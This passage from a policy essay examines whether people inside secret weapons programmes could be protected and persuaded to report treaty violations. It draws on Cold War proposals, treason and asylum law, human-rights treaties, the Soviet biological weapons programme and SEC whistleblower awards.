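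A reporting channel could also serve espionage. Under Portnoy's procedure, each government would see the reports about its rival, and some would describe lawful military work that the rival was entitled to keep secret. A rival's agents could also file reports to get inspectors into a building they wanted to see. Portnoy replied that governments that freely sign a treaty want it to last, so neither would make unreasonable demands. He cited a study of interwar arms agreements, which found that states mostly kept the treaties they had negotiated and broke those that others had imposed on them. Freely negotiated treaties also tend to require less of states, which may explain part of the difference.

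He then partly withdrew the argument, noting that one government might sincerely believe that only an inspection could settle whether a report was true, while the other was just as sure that the inspection was a cover for spying. An agency with its own analysts could check reports without showing them to the rival, but MIRI's drafters expected the strongest powers to insist on checking reports themselves.

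Democracies also worry that people would report on them far more often than on dictatorships. An American engineer can hire a lawyer and talk to a senator, but a Soviet engineer could do neither. The same clause might therefore produce many accusations against the United States and none against the Soviet Union, and a US senator could reasonably object to ratifying it.

Some writers Portnoy cites thought instead that an autocratic system would produce more reporters than the West. He added that Soviet citizens were used to helping enforce the law, for example in comrades' courts, where neighbours and workmates judged minor offences. That experience seems a poor guide to whether they would report the state's violations, because people in those courts were helping the state, not exposing it.

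The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had a better answer in the essay collection *Arms Control* (Daedalus, 1960). He wanted national leaders to tell their people repeatedly that they had a duty to cooperate with inspectors. The main purpose was to commit the leaders, since a government that has taught its people to welcome inspectors will find it harder to ask them to hide things. He compared this to the American exhibition of consumer goods in Moscow. Soviet officials felt they had to respond, so they displayed Soviet cars, television sets and housing by the entrance, which gave official approval to the public's wish for such things. Pool conceded that no inspection would work against a whole population determined to deceive the inspectors. His method also assumes that officials take a leader's speeches at face value, although people in a police state learn to distinguish speeches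 from orders.

Asylum causes the most resentment, because it looks like recruiting. On 6 September 1960 the Soviet government presented two American mathematicians, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, at a press conference in Moscow. They had worked on codes at the National Security Agency. According to *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960), from the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, they described the agency's organisation and methods, objected to American flights over Soviet territory and called their government's policies dangerous to world peace. They also said they had personal reasons for wanting to become Soviet citizens. Two committees of the House of Representatives held rival hearings on the affair.

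A carefully written clause would not have covered Martin and Mitchell, because they were not reporting a treaty violation to an inspectorate. But if a treaty had guaranteed resettlement abroad to anyone who reported a violation, people in their position would have had good reason to describe the flights as a violation. Governments would find such a guarantee somewhat less objectionable if it sent people to a neutral country instead of the rival.

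Supporters can also point to the UN General Assembly's 1967 declaration on territorial asylum, under which no state may regard a grant of asylum to a persecuted person as an unfriendly act. But that declaration applies to people who arrive asking for refuge. A reporting clause would advertise refuge in advance to another country's officials, and their government could understandably consider that unfriendly.

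### Treason law and the American constitution

A government would probably already have a law under which it could prosecute one of its own people who reported its violations. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, compared national laws. Evidence that a state is breaking an arms treaty nearly always concerns national defence, and in the United States someone who wilfully passes defence secrets to a person not entitled to them can go to prison for up to ten years. American treason law is much narrower and covers only making war on the country or helping its enemies.

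Russia's treason law of November 2012 is harsher on people who report violations. It covers help given to a foreign state or an "international organization" that is directed at harming Russia's security, so a prosecutor could apply it to a letter to an inspectorate by reading it only slightly broadly. Chinese law includes scientific and technological matters in its definition of state secrets and gives judges wide discretion over what counts as espionage.

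A treaty could require states to change these laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to pass criminal laws that bind their own people, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative accepts this as a precedent. But the Initiative's working group, which included officials from the US State and Energy Departments, thought any protection for people who report violations would have to exclude those who disclose classified information. The group expected any attempt to override classification to fail.

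This is probably right about what Washington would accept, but excluding clearance holders would defeat the purpose, because nearly everyone who knows about a secret weapons programme holds a clearance. A government could also shrink the protected group further by classifying more information. The working group added that countries do not share a definition of a security clearance, and that a careless exclusion could frighten off the many former officials who now work on arms control at think tanks.

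Louis Henkin, a law professor, studied the American side of the question in a 1958 book that accompanied Melman's study. In *Henkin*, a review of the book, Stein (1961) reports that Henkin found most of a likely inspection system compatible with the Constitution. Henkin thought arms control need be no more burdensome for citizens than the control of narcotics, liquor or firearms, but that searching homes without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination was easier to deal with, because Congress could grant immunity to people it compelled to answer.

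A duty to report would need the same remedy for anyone who had worked on the forbidden weapon. Henkin also expected "new and difficult issues" if an international body gave orders directly to American citizens, and preferred to let the national government regulate them. His view favours Bohn's reliance on national laws over Clark and Sohn's world law, although he thought Congress would still have the power to pass a law that conflicted with the treaty.

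Daniel Partan, another American lawyer, found that the Constitution "quite possibly" allowed a disarmament agreement that regulated citizens, but recommended amendments to remove the doubt. Neither man seems to have seen the Constitution as the main obstacle.

Secrecy was harder to reconcile with inspection. *International Inspection* (1959), an article on how to turn such proposals into working institutions, quotes Henkin's remark that there was "an air of unreality" about discussing inspection on this scale. Such inspection might virtually end classified information and prosecutions for espionage. The article adds that paying citizens for information would conflict with national ideas of loyalty and treason.

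### Stated reasons and suspected motives

Governments have given reasons for resisting inspection in general, and scholars have often suspected other motives. In September 1960 the Soviet delegation at the International Atomic Energy Agency accused the United States of wanting to pry into other countries' reactors. Western scholars whom Portnoy cites thought an important reason for Soviet secrecy was fear of a Western first strike, since a country with fewer missiles has more to lose if the enemy knows where they are. If they were right, a reporting clause would have alarmed the Soviet government even if it did not intend to cheat.

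In other cases, a government is suspected of not wanting the agreement at all. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes a proposed ban that some governments or their supporters called impossible to verify, although other analysts had made a strong case that it was highly verifiable. Such episodes encouraged the belief that complaints about verification were a cover for opposing the ban. SIPRI also accepts that most arms-control proposals raise genuine concerns about verification, and that these are hard to tell apart from spurious ones.

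One way to distinguish concern for lawful secrets from opposition to the treaty is to offer limits on what a reporter may disclose, to whom, and in what detail. A government worried about secrets should be interested in such limits, while one that opposes the treaty will find each new limit inadequate. Nobody has run this test on a reporting clause, so the motives behind the resistance still largely have to be inferred.

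### Khrushchev's promise

The best-known statement on the subject by a head of government is Nikita Khrushchev's acceptance of reporting by citizens. On 26 September 1960 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for several of the Pugwash scientists' conferences, held a lunch for Khrushchev, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly. A Dr Hill said he supported the Soviet proposals for general disarmament, but that violations would be possible in the remote regions of large countries. He asked what Khrushchev thought of having the population report suspected violations to an international agency.

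In the *New York Times* version, which Portnoy reprints, Khrushchev solemnly accepted everything the scientist had said and added, "I am ready to undersign such a proposal at any time." In the Soviet edition of his speeches, he welcomes the idea on behalf of the Soviet government and says that he can sign it, but the words "at any time" do not appear. The difference may be due only to translation. He did not mention immunity, asylum or a secure channel in either version, and Hill had not asked about them.

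The promise is less impressive when read with his other remarks that month. In his speech at the same lunch, Khrushchov invited the Western press to submit its own definitions of control, saying that once states agreed on complete disarmament there would be nothing left to argue about. He also interrupted the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at the United Nations to shout that the Soviet Union would accept any form of control if the West accepted the Soviet disarmament proposals. Citizen reporting was one of many things he was willing to promise on a condition he had little reason to expect the West to meet.

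The Soviet government was much more cautious when it had to decide on actual inspections. The FAS newsletter records that the Soviet bloc was refusing to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect reactors. In the talks on banning nuclear tests, Moscow had offered three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States suggested twenty. On 7 October, Khrushchov told journalists that his government would not accept a UN decision on replacing the Secretary-General even if 99 per cent of members voted for it. An inspectorate acting on a citizen's letter would sometimes have had to overrule Moscow on much more sensitive matters.

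Szilard took the Soviet interest seriously, and he may have been right to. Western governments could easily have tested whether it was genuine by handing over a draft. Portnoy made a similar point eleven years later, writing that proposing the scheme was perhaps the only accurate way to gauge how governments would respond. The offer appears to have had no result, and the arms treaties that Moscow later signed contain nothing like it.

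### Treaties that protect satellites

The superpowers did agree to protect monitoring equipment. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The treaty protected an American satellite photographing a Soviet missile field, but a Soviet engineer who worked there and wrote to an international body about it had no protection.

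Treaties with international inspectors have also lacked guarantees for people who report violations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 imposes obligations on states, and its article on inspections covers nuclear material and facilities. The treaty has no provision on people who report a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's founding statute gives inspectors access to people whose jobs involve safeguarded material, but it does not protect those people if they say something their government dislikes.

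The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has more provisions on individuals, mostly on punishing them. Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for its people to do what the treaty forbids. A separate annex protects the confidential information that states and companies give to inspectors. Inspectors may interview staff at a site, but only "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party", so a chemist who wanted to reveal a hidden store of nerve agent in an interview would have to do it in front of an official of the government hiding it.

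The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, also requires members to forbid their people to carry out nuclear explosions and offers no protection to anyone who reports one. A state that requests an on-site inspection must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both, so a letter from a miner who dug the test shaft might not qualify. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that requests a challenge inspection must explain what caused its concern, which leaves more room for information from individuals.

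None of the three treaties has a reporting clause, and neither does the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The closest thing to an exception is resolution 1441, which the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq in 2002. It allowed inspectors to take Iraqi weapons scientists and their families abroad for interviews.

### Citizens as sensors

American officials became interested in the public again around 2012, but mainly as a source of data. In 2009, a Pentagon research agency had tied down ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. More than 4,300 teams took part. A group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found all ten in under nine hours, largely by rewarding people for recruiting others to the search.

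Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that citizens could help detect treaty violations with the sensors in their mobile phones, as Bansak (2012) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One idea was an app that would record tremors. A single phone shaking might mean that someone had bumped a table, but thousands shaking at almost the same moment could indicate an earthquake or an underground nuclear test. Bansak also listed formal systems for whistleblowers among the less high-tech possible methods. Officials asked how they could protect participants from their own authorities, and thought it might be possible to hide the source of a reading even if its location was public.

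The Nuclear Threat Initiative took this change furthest. It worked with senior officials from the US Departments of Defense, Energy and State and from the governments of Norway, Sweden and Britain. Its study redefined societal verification as a process by which states and international organisations use information that individuals and expert communities generate. The study explicitly ruled out asking citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". In its opening example, a popular blogger posts a commercial satellite picture of an unexplained building. Outside specialists discuss what the building might be, while government analysts search local media, photographs and records of attempted purchases.

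This appeals to governments because nobody in the example breaks a secrecy law or needs asylum, and officials still decide whether the treaty has been violated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative rejected the name "inspection by the people" partly because it understated officials' role in that decision. The officials who revived Rotblat's term had kept his interest in the public but largely left out the insiders he most wanted to protect.

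### Protections that states have accepted elsewhere

Outside arms control, states have accepted much more. The provisions below all protect people who give information or make complaints, though not always to an international body.

| Provision | Exact words | Nuclear-armed members |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 34 | States "undertake not to hinder in any way the effective exercise of this right" | Britain, France |
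| Optional Protocol to the UN torture convention, Articles 15 and 21 | No sanction for communicating "any information, whether true or false" | Britain, France |
| Aarhus Convention on environmental rights, Article 3(8) | People using their rights "shall not be penalized, persecuted or harassed in any way" | Britain, France |
| UN Convention against Corruption, Article 33 | Each state "shall consider" protecting people who report "in good faith and on reasonable grounds" | All except North Korea |

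Article 34 gives people the right to take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights. Portnoy used the body that screened these complaints at the time as a model for handling reports of arms violations. The court has enforced the rule against hindering complaints. In *Akdivar v. Turkey* (1996), villagers complained that soldiers had burned their homes, and Turkish authorities then questioned some of them about their complaints. The court held that the questioning breached the earlier version of Article 34.

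But applicants must claim to be victims of a violation of their own rights. An engineer who has found a hidden missile is not a victim unless the state punishes her for saying so. If it does, the convention can help her, even in matters of national security. Constantin Bucur, an employee of the Romanian intelligence service, revealed at a press conference in 1996 that it was illegally tapping telephones, and a Romanian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In 2013, nearly seventeen years after he spoke out, the European court ruled that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

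The torture-prevention protocol of 2002 comes closest to what designers of arms treaties have wanted. Article 21, the better known of its two provisions, protects people who talk to a country's own monitoring body. Article 15 uses almost the same words to protect people who talk to the UN subcommittee that visits prisons and police stations. Both protect information "whether true or false", which goes further than the model nuclear convention, whose drafters could not agree on whether to require good faith. Article 14 allows the subcommittee to interview prisoners, and anyone else it thinks may have useful information, "without witnesses", so prison guards can talk to it in private. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow chemists to talk to inspectors in private.

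Even these rules depend on the cooperation of the state being visited. In October 2017 the subcommittee suspended its visit to Rwanda, complaining of obstruction and of interviewees who feared reprisals. It could explain why it left, but it could not remove those prisoners from the state's custody.

The Aarhus Convention gives people rights to environmental information and a say in decisions. In 2012, police in Belarus detained activists who opposed a new nuclear power station, and the convention's compliance committee later found that the country had broken Article 3(8). In 2021 Belarus dissolved Ecohome, one of the groups involved. The convention's other members voted to suspend Belarus's rights and privileges under it, and Belarus withdrew in 2022.

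At the same 2021 meeting the members created the post of special rapporteur on environmental defenders, which a weapons inspectorate might well copy. The rapporteur can take up cases quickly, while people are still in danger, by writing to the government, using diplomatic contacts or going public. Michel Forst became the first to hold the post in 2022. In July 2024 he publicly condemned the four-year sentence that an English court had given Daniel Shaw for his part in planning a motorway protest. Shaw was a protester rather than someone who had reported a violation, and Forst had no power to release him. The post is attractive because the rapporteur can act quickly, whereas the compliance committee took years to rule on the arrests in Belarus.

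The 2003 corruption convention has by far the most members of the four treaties, and the weakest clause on people who report. States need only consider protecting them, and the reports go to the "competent authorities", which in practice usually means domestic ones. By contrast, Article 32, which comes just before this clause, requires states to take measures within their means to protect witnesses from retaliation. The difference may well arise because a witness normally appears in a case that the state has chosen to bring, while someone who reports may start one that it would prefer to avoid. Article 32 also asks states to consider agreements to relocate witnesses abroad, but none of the four treaties gives people who report a right of asylum.

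### Why weapons are harder

The texts and memberships of these treaties suggest several explanations, though the negotiators may have had others in mind. One is that a false report about weapons can do more harm than a false report about prisons. If a prisoner invents a story about torture, UN visitors lose some time and the government suffers some embarrassment. Any details the prisoner reveals about the prison's layout have little military value. A false report about missiles can expose a lawful secret to a rival or start a crisis, so governments are much less likely to agree to protect reports about weapons "whether true or false".

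People who report torture also differ from people who report weapons violations. A torture victim has a personal grievance that most of the public understands, and a government can't easily call him a traitor for describing what happened to him. Someone who knows about a hidden weapons laboratory has usually promised to keep it secret as part of a paid job.

The most important difference is probably that human-rights treaties can work without the worst offenders. Prisoners in France gain from private interviews with UN visitors even if China never allows any. But France will not give up its nuclear weapons under a treaty that Russia has refused to sign. An arms treaty therefore needs the consent of the states most likely to object to a reporting clause, and any one of them can demand that the clause be removed as a condition of joining. Human-rights treaties can keep a strong clause and let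 those states stay outside, as most nuclear-armed states have done. Russia accepted the European court's authority in 1998, but the Council of Europe expelled it after it invaded Ukraine, and it ceased to be a party to the convention in September 2022.

Britain and France, both nuclear-armed, have nevertheless accepted outside scrutiny under the European convention of how they treat people who reveal secrets. The Bucur case suggests that this scrutiny can extend to an intelligence service. At first, states could choose whether to allow individual complaints, which began in 1955 after six states had agreed to them. Britain accepted them in 1966 and France in 1981, and the right to complain became compulsory for all members only in 1998.

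An arms treaty could begin in the same way, with a clause on immunity and private interviews that each member could accept when ready. A government planning to cheat would refuse it, but so would some honest governments, so a refusal would prove little by itself. Still, because the clause would be optional, it would not give the most reluctant state a reason to block the treaty, and inspectors would know in which countries an engineer could safely talk to them.

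## Would people inside a secret programme report it?

Even a generous treaty clause protecting people who report violations is useless if nobody inside a secret programme uses it. Supporters such as Melman believed that at least one of the thousands of workers in such a programme would report it.

### The arithmetic of many insiders

Suppose n people know enough to report a violation, and each would independently do so with probability p. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of a report is about 95 per cent with 300 insiders and about 10 per cent with 10 insiders.

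| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If n people know a secret and each has a small probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p, the expected number of reports. When that number is three, the chance is about 95 per cent. A government can therefore protect a secret equally well by telling a tenth as many people or by making each person a tenth as likely to talk. Baker and colleagues similarly write that the effectiveness of a reporting programme depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices".

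Dividing work into compartments reduces the number of people who know enough to report a violation. Portnoy quotes Arthur Dean, an American test-ban negotiator, who wrote in 1966 that even high Soviet officials knew only part of the total picture. As a partial remedy, Melman proposed making every government list the places where it did confidential work of any kind. A cheating government would leave some off the list, but anyone who worked at one of those sites could simply report that it was missing, even without understanding what the site was for.

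Shared loyalty, which protected the underground workshops in Palestine, is a bigger problem for the formula. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole staff believes in the project, in which case nobody will report it. Otherwise the staff has doubts, and each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 300 people reports falls from 95 to 50 per cent, and adding another 3,000 people would hardly raise it.

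Governments can also choose staff for their loyalty. Portnoy quotes a 1963 argument that idealistic researchers would be weak links in a vast secret project unless the state had frightened them or picked them for fanatical patriotism. The writer thought that fanatical patriots were seldom creative, but a weapons programme also needs many competent people who are not especially creative.

Fear, like loyalty, spreads through a group. One arrest can silence a whole laboratory, and each of 300 people may wait for someone else to take the risk. Sometimes this helps the inspectorate, because an accident or a change of government may persuade many people to talk at once. Reports would then tend to come in clusters, and a government could finish a weapon during one of the long gaps between them.

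### What people told pollsters

The sociologist William Evan tried to measure willingness to report for Melman's study. In March 1958, pollsters interviewed 3,629 people in six countries. They first asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would make sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles. They then asked about making it each person's duty to report secret attempts. Finally, they asked people whether they themselves would report it to the organisation's local office if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

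| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |

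Some of the samples were poor. The Indian pollsters covered only two states and Delhi, and 61 of the 250 people they interviewed were women. In Japan, 43 per cent of those interviewed were college graduates. Evan could not poll the Soviet Union.

Portnoy thought the last question badly designed, because the answers don't show how many people thought "someone" might be their own government or a person acting on its authority. The American answers suggest that he was right to worry. Support in the United States rose as the questions demanded more, though Evan had expected it to fall, and more people said they would report to the inspectorate than wanted it to exist. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted. Their willingness to report makes more sense if they were picturing a criminal or a foreign agent rather than the Pentagon.

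Evan also questioned 76 New York members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. Only 53 per cent favoured inspection, but 59 per cent said they would report violations.

The most encouraging result was that 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report, against 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat relied on this when he called them the key group. But the poll included only 51 scientists and engineers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 92 per cent. Evan also combined the results from all six countries, and if most of the 51 were American or Japanese, their nationality might explain their answers just as well as their profession.

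Evan did not treat the answers as a forecast of conduct. Most people had never considered the question before, so he thought their opinions were probably weak. He did expect a treaty to help, because people tend to accept a law once it is in force. Support might even grow, he wrote, "barring government efforts to undermine the agreement". That condition may not hold where an inspectorate most needs reports, in a country whose government is secretly breaking the agreement.

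Melman argued that if only half of those who favoured the idea acted on it, that would still be massive support. Half the American figure would give each insider a 40 per cent chance of reporting, and the formula then gives a 95 per cent chance of a report from a group of only six. Governments keep secrets among much larger groups, so the poll cannot have measured p, the chance that an insider would report.

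Johan Galtung surveyed Norwegians in 1964 and, according to Portnoy, an overwhelming percentage favoured the idea of people reporting violations and were willing to cooperate personally. Norway had no nuclear weapons, so its people had little reason to imagine their own government as the violator. In 1993 Rotblat suggested repeating the 1958 poll and including the former Soviet countries and states that wanted nuclear weapons. Nobody seems to have repeated it. A useful repeat would name respondents' own government as the violator and mention the prison sentence for reporting it.

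### Secret arms in Germany and Palestine

Melman's study also examined how people who knew about real secret arms production had behaved. In both Weimar Germany and British-ruled Palestine, he found a core of people who believed in a cause, accepted personal risk for it, and learned what inspectors expected an ordinary business to look like. A government, or something like one, and much of the population shielded them, and none of this required a small workforce.

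Germany is the harder case for supporters of reporting, because part of the population opposed rearmament and Allied commissions were looking for violations, though with varying energy. German organisations still made arms in factories that also did ordinary work, hid parts inside hollow walls, and stored packaged weapons by keeping them moving by rail between stations. Clerks and railwaymen must have handled those packages, though many probably did not know what was inside.

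Some Germans, such as Ossietzky and Kreiser, did speak out, but to newspaper readers. Many Germans saw helping the Allied inspectors as betrayal. Solidarity was even stronger in Palestine, where the underground army kept its arms system running for about twenty years.

Melman believed that public support on the scale of the 1958 poll could have thwarted secret production in both places, which seems too hopeful. Germany already had opponents of rearmament, and it rearmed anyway. The attitude of the people doing the secret work mattered more, and most of them had joined because they believed in it. But anyone in Germany who reported the work risked prosecution for treason, so the German case is evidence of how people behave without a guarantee.

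### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The largest modern case is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet government helped write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and production of germ weapons. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, it claimed to have none. In fact it was expanding its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later estimated that about 70,000 scientists and technicians had worked on biological weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 40,000 people worked for Biopreparat, some 9,000 of them scientists and engineers.

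Western governments had suspicions long before an insider confirmed them. In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a fatal germ accident at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax had killed people that year, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The CIA blamed weapons research, as The Spectator (1993) recounted, and the Kremlin denied it. CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, counts six or seven American protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention, and rumours of an accident were not enough to settle the dispute.

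Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a visit to France. His account revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The British and American governments privately confronted Moscow in May 1990. Foreign visitors first saw the sites in 1991, although their hosts still lied about what they were seeing.

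Alibek, who is often named beside Pasechnik, defected only in the autumn of 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. By then President Boris Yeltsin had ordered the programme to end and privately admitted that Soviet officials had lied. Alibek supplied a great deal of detail, but there was already little doubt that the violation had taken place. Pasechnik is the only publicly named major defector from the programme who left while the Soviet Union still existed.

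CISSM's account, which summarises a history of the programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, helps explain why so few people spoke. Biopreparat gave its staff layers of cover stories. The outermost was that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of its work. People with more access were told that the rest was defence against germ weapons. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the purpose was attack. At Vector, the main virus institute, that was 30 people out of 4,200. If each person who knew had a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 26 per cent with 30 people and nearly 100 per cent with 4,200.

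People probably knew more than their clearances allowed. Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only a naive youngster could have failed to understand what the work was for. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that military scientists let information slip to civilian colleagues at work and while relaxing together. But people could guess that a laboratory made weapons without knowing that this broke a treaty. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention. *Pravda* had announced that the convention was in force but had not printed the articles containing its main prohibitions.

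Scientists at the military institutes did know about the treaty. Their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it too, and that their job was to defend the motherland. The United States had itself encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information about a secret American programme until 1971. CISSM finds no trace of the deception in the available Politburo papers, and none of the historians' informants had heard of it, so it may have made no difference in the laboratories.

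Leading scientists also had a professional reason to keep quiet, since the programme paid for their field. In 1971 several of them had urged the party leadership to use new biological techniques for weapons, largely because they wanted money for molecular genetics, in which the country was behind. A poll asking scientists about a hypothetical programme would not reveal this kind of interest.

Two KGB departments in each institute of the Soviet biological weapons programme controlled documents and communications, and people remained afraid after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Russia has since made it a crime to reveal information about the programme. In roughly a decade of research, Leitenberg and Zilinskas managed to interview about a dozen of its former scientists. Zilinskas writes that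 none of the military officers who ran the programme has ever spoken about it, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

An exchange in 1990 shows how normal the silence had become. Alibek, still in his post, brought the foreign ministry a reply to the British and American accusations. The deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Both men knew their government was lying about a treaty violation, but the government still gave that reply.

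Biopreparat was founded in the mid-1970s, about fifteen years before Pasechnik left. Melman allowed two years for building a secret missile force. If major defections occurred on average once every fifteen years, the chance of one during a two-year project would be about 12 per cent. This is a rough estimate from a single case, but it is much lower than the estimates based on the size of the workforce.

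Supporters can fairly answer that nobody had offered these scientists a guarantee. American and Soviet negotiators had removed the verification provisions from the British draft of the convention, so there was no inspectorate to report to. No treaty promised asylum, and some of Pasechnik's colleagues might have followed him sooner if one had. The case is good evidence that a police state can employ tens of thousands of people on a violation for years without losing its secret, but much weaker evidence about how many of them a guarantee would have persuaded to report it.

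Pasechnik's defection also supports Melman on one point. One well-placed person told two governments more than they had learned in a decade of suspicion, and Soviet officials had to start answering questions about particular institutes.

### Paying people to report companies

Domestic reward programmes show how people respond when the law protects and pays them for reporting violations. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The law also forbids employers to retaliate against them.

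The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. One successful informant had explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and helped staff to prepare subpoenas, which is help that investigators can rarely get from documents alone. This person received nothing at the time because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

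SEC whistleblower awards have become much less generous. The agency's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) reports over $255 million for 47 people, about $5.4 million each, compared with about $1.3 million each in 2025. The SEC then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August the total was running slightly ahead of 2025, but Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) found that the average award had never been smaller.

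So protection and payment can bring in thousands of reports a year, some of them very good. We cannot calculate p from these figures, because nobody knows how many people saw a fraud and said nothing. Not all the informants were insiders, either. The most common complaints were about market manipulation and fraudulent investment offers, which a customer or investor can often spot from outside. We also cannot use the figures to separate the effect of the money from that of the legal protection.

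Several features of the SEC's award programme would be hard to copy in an arms treaty. The SEC pays awards from penalties it collects from offenders. An inspectorate could not expect a nuclear-armed state to pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the awards. The SEC also cut eight awards in 2025 because the informant had waited too long to report, and four because the informant had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. Most useful informants in a secret weapons programme would have both delayed reporting and taken part or profited, so an inspectorate that copied those rules would discourage its best sources.

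The bigger difference is what people stand to lose. Someone who reports a company may lose a job and a career, but money can make up for much of that, the government is on their side, and they can go on living in their own country. Someone who reports the state may also lose their country and the relatives who stay behind. Szilard's offer of a million dollars in 1961 would be worth more than ten million today, several times the average SEC award, but it would not have protected an engineer's parents from the police.

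China was among the five foreign countries from which the SEC received the most tips in 2025. People there are evidently willing to report financial wrongdoing to an American agency, which is somewhat encouraging for an inspectorate. But reporting a fraudulent share offering is very different from reporting a military laboratory. The SEC's experience is probably most useful for violations that a company hides from its own government, such as an undeclared data centre under an AI treaty. In such cases the state would want the report, and it could fine the company and pay the reporter from the fine.

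## Could asylum and protection reach the people who need them?

A country can do very little to protect someone who has not yet reached it. A promise of asylum might have persuaded more Soviet scientists to report the germ weapons programme, but most would still have needed to get past Soviet border guards.

Suppose the engineer in China who reported a military laboratory's undeclared chips wants to leave with her husband and their nine-year-old son, while her parents stay behind. The police have begun questioning everyone who worked at the laboratory. The table compares what she would get under the AI draft by Scher and colleagues with what she would get under the model nuclear treaty in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008) if she had reported a hidden warhead instead.

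| Step | Nuclear model | 2025 AI draft | What the accused state still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | General civil and political rights | Ban on restricting movement in retaliation | Passports, border checks and exit bans |
| Safe transit | – | Safe-conduct documents and coordinated transit | Whether its border guards honour the documents |
| Admission | Right of asylum in every other member state | Members offer asylum or humanitarian protection | Pressure on its allies to refuse |
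| Legal status | Asylum, with no details | Asylum or a possibly temporary status | Renewal of her passport and other papers |
| Extradition | Members may extradite people accused of breaking the treaty | Ban on retaliatory prosecution, but no rule on extradition | Which charges it brings |
| Resettlement | Protection by the Agency and all members | Unspecified "assistance" | Her savings, pension and home |
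| Relatives left behind | – | Ban on retaliation against family and close associates | Almost everything |

### Getting out of the country

The 1951 Refugee Convention cannot help the family while it is still in its own country. The Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. In its handbook for officials who decide claims, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, allows no exceptions to the requirement to be abroad.

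The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to restrict the right to leave a country on national security grounds, but only within limits. In 1999 the UN committee that monitors the Covenant said a state could not stop people from leaving merely because they held state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Igor Bartik had worked for a Russian rocket design bureau, and the authorities later refused him a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. The court observed that he could have passed on secrets without going abroad, so keeping him in Russia did little to protect them.

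These rulings help people who know secrets but have not disclosed them. The engineer has disclosed one, so she could be treated as a criminal suspect, and a government may ordinarily stop a suspect from leaving. China has also signed the Covenant without ratifying it. The engineer might be unable to travel even before anyone suspected her, since The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

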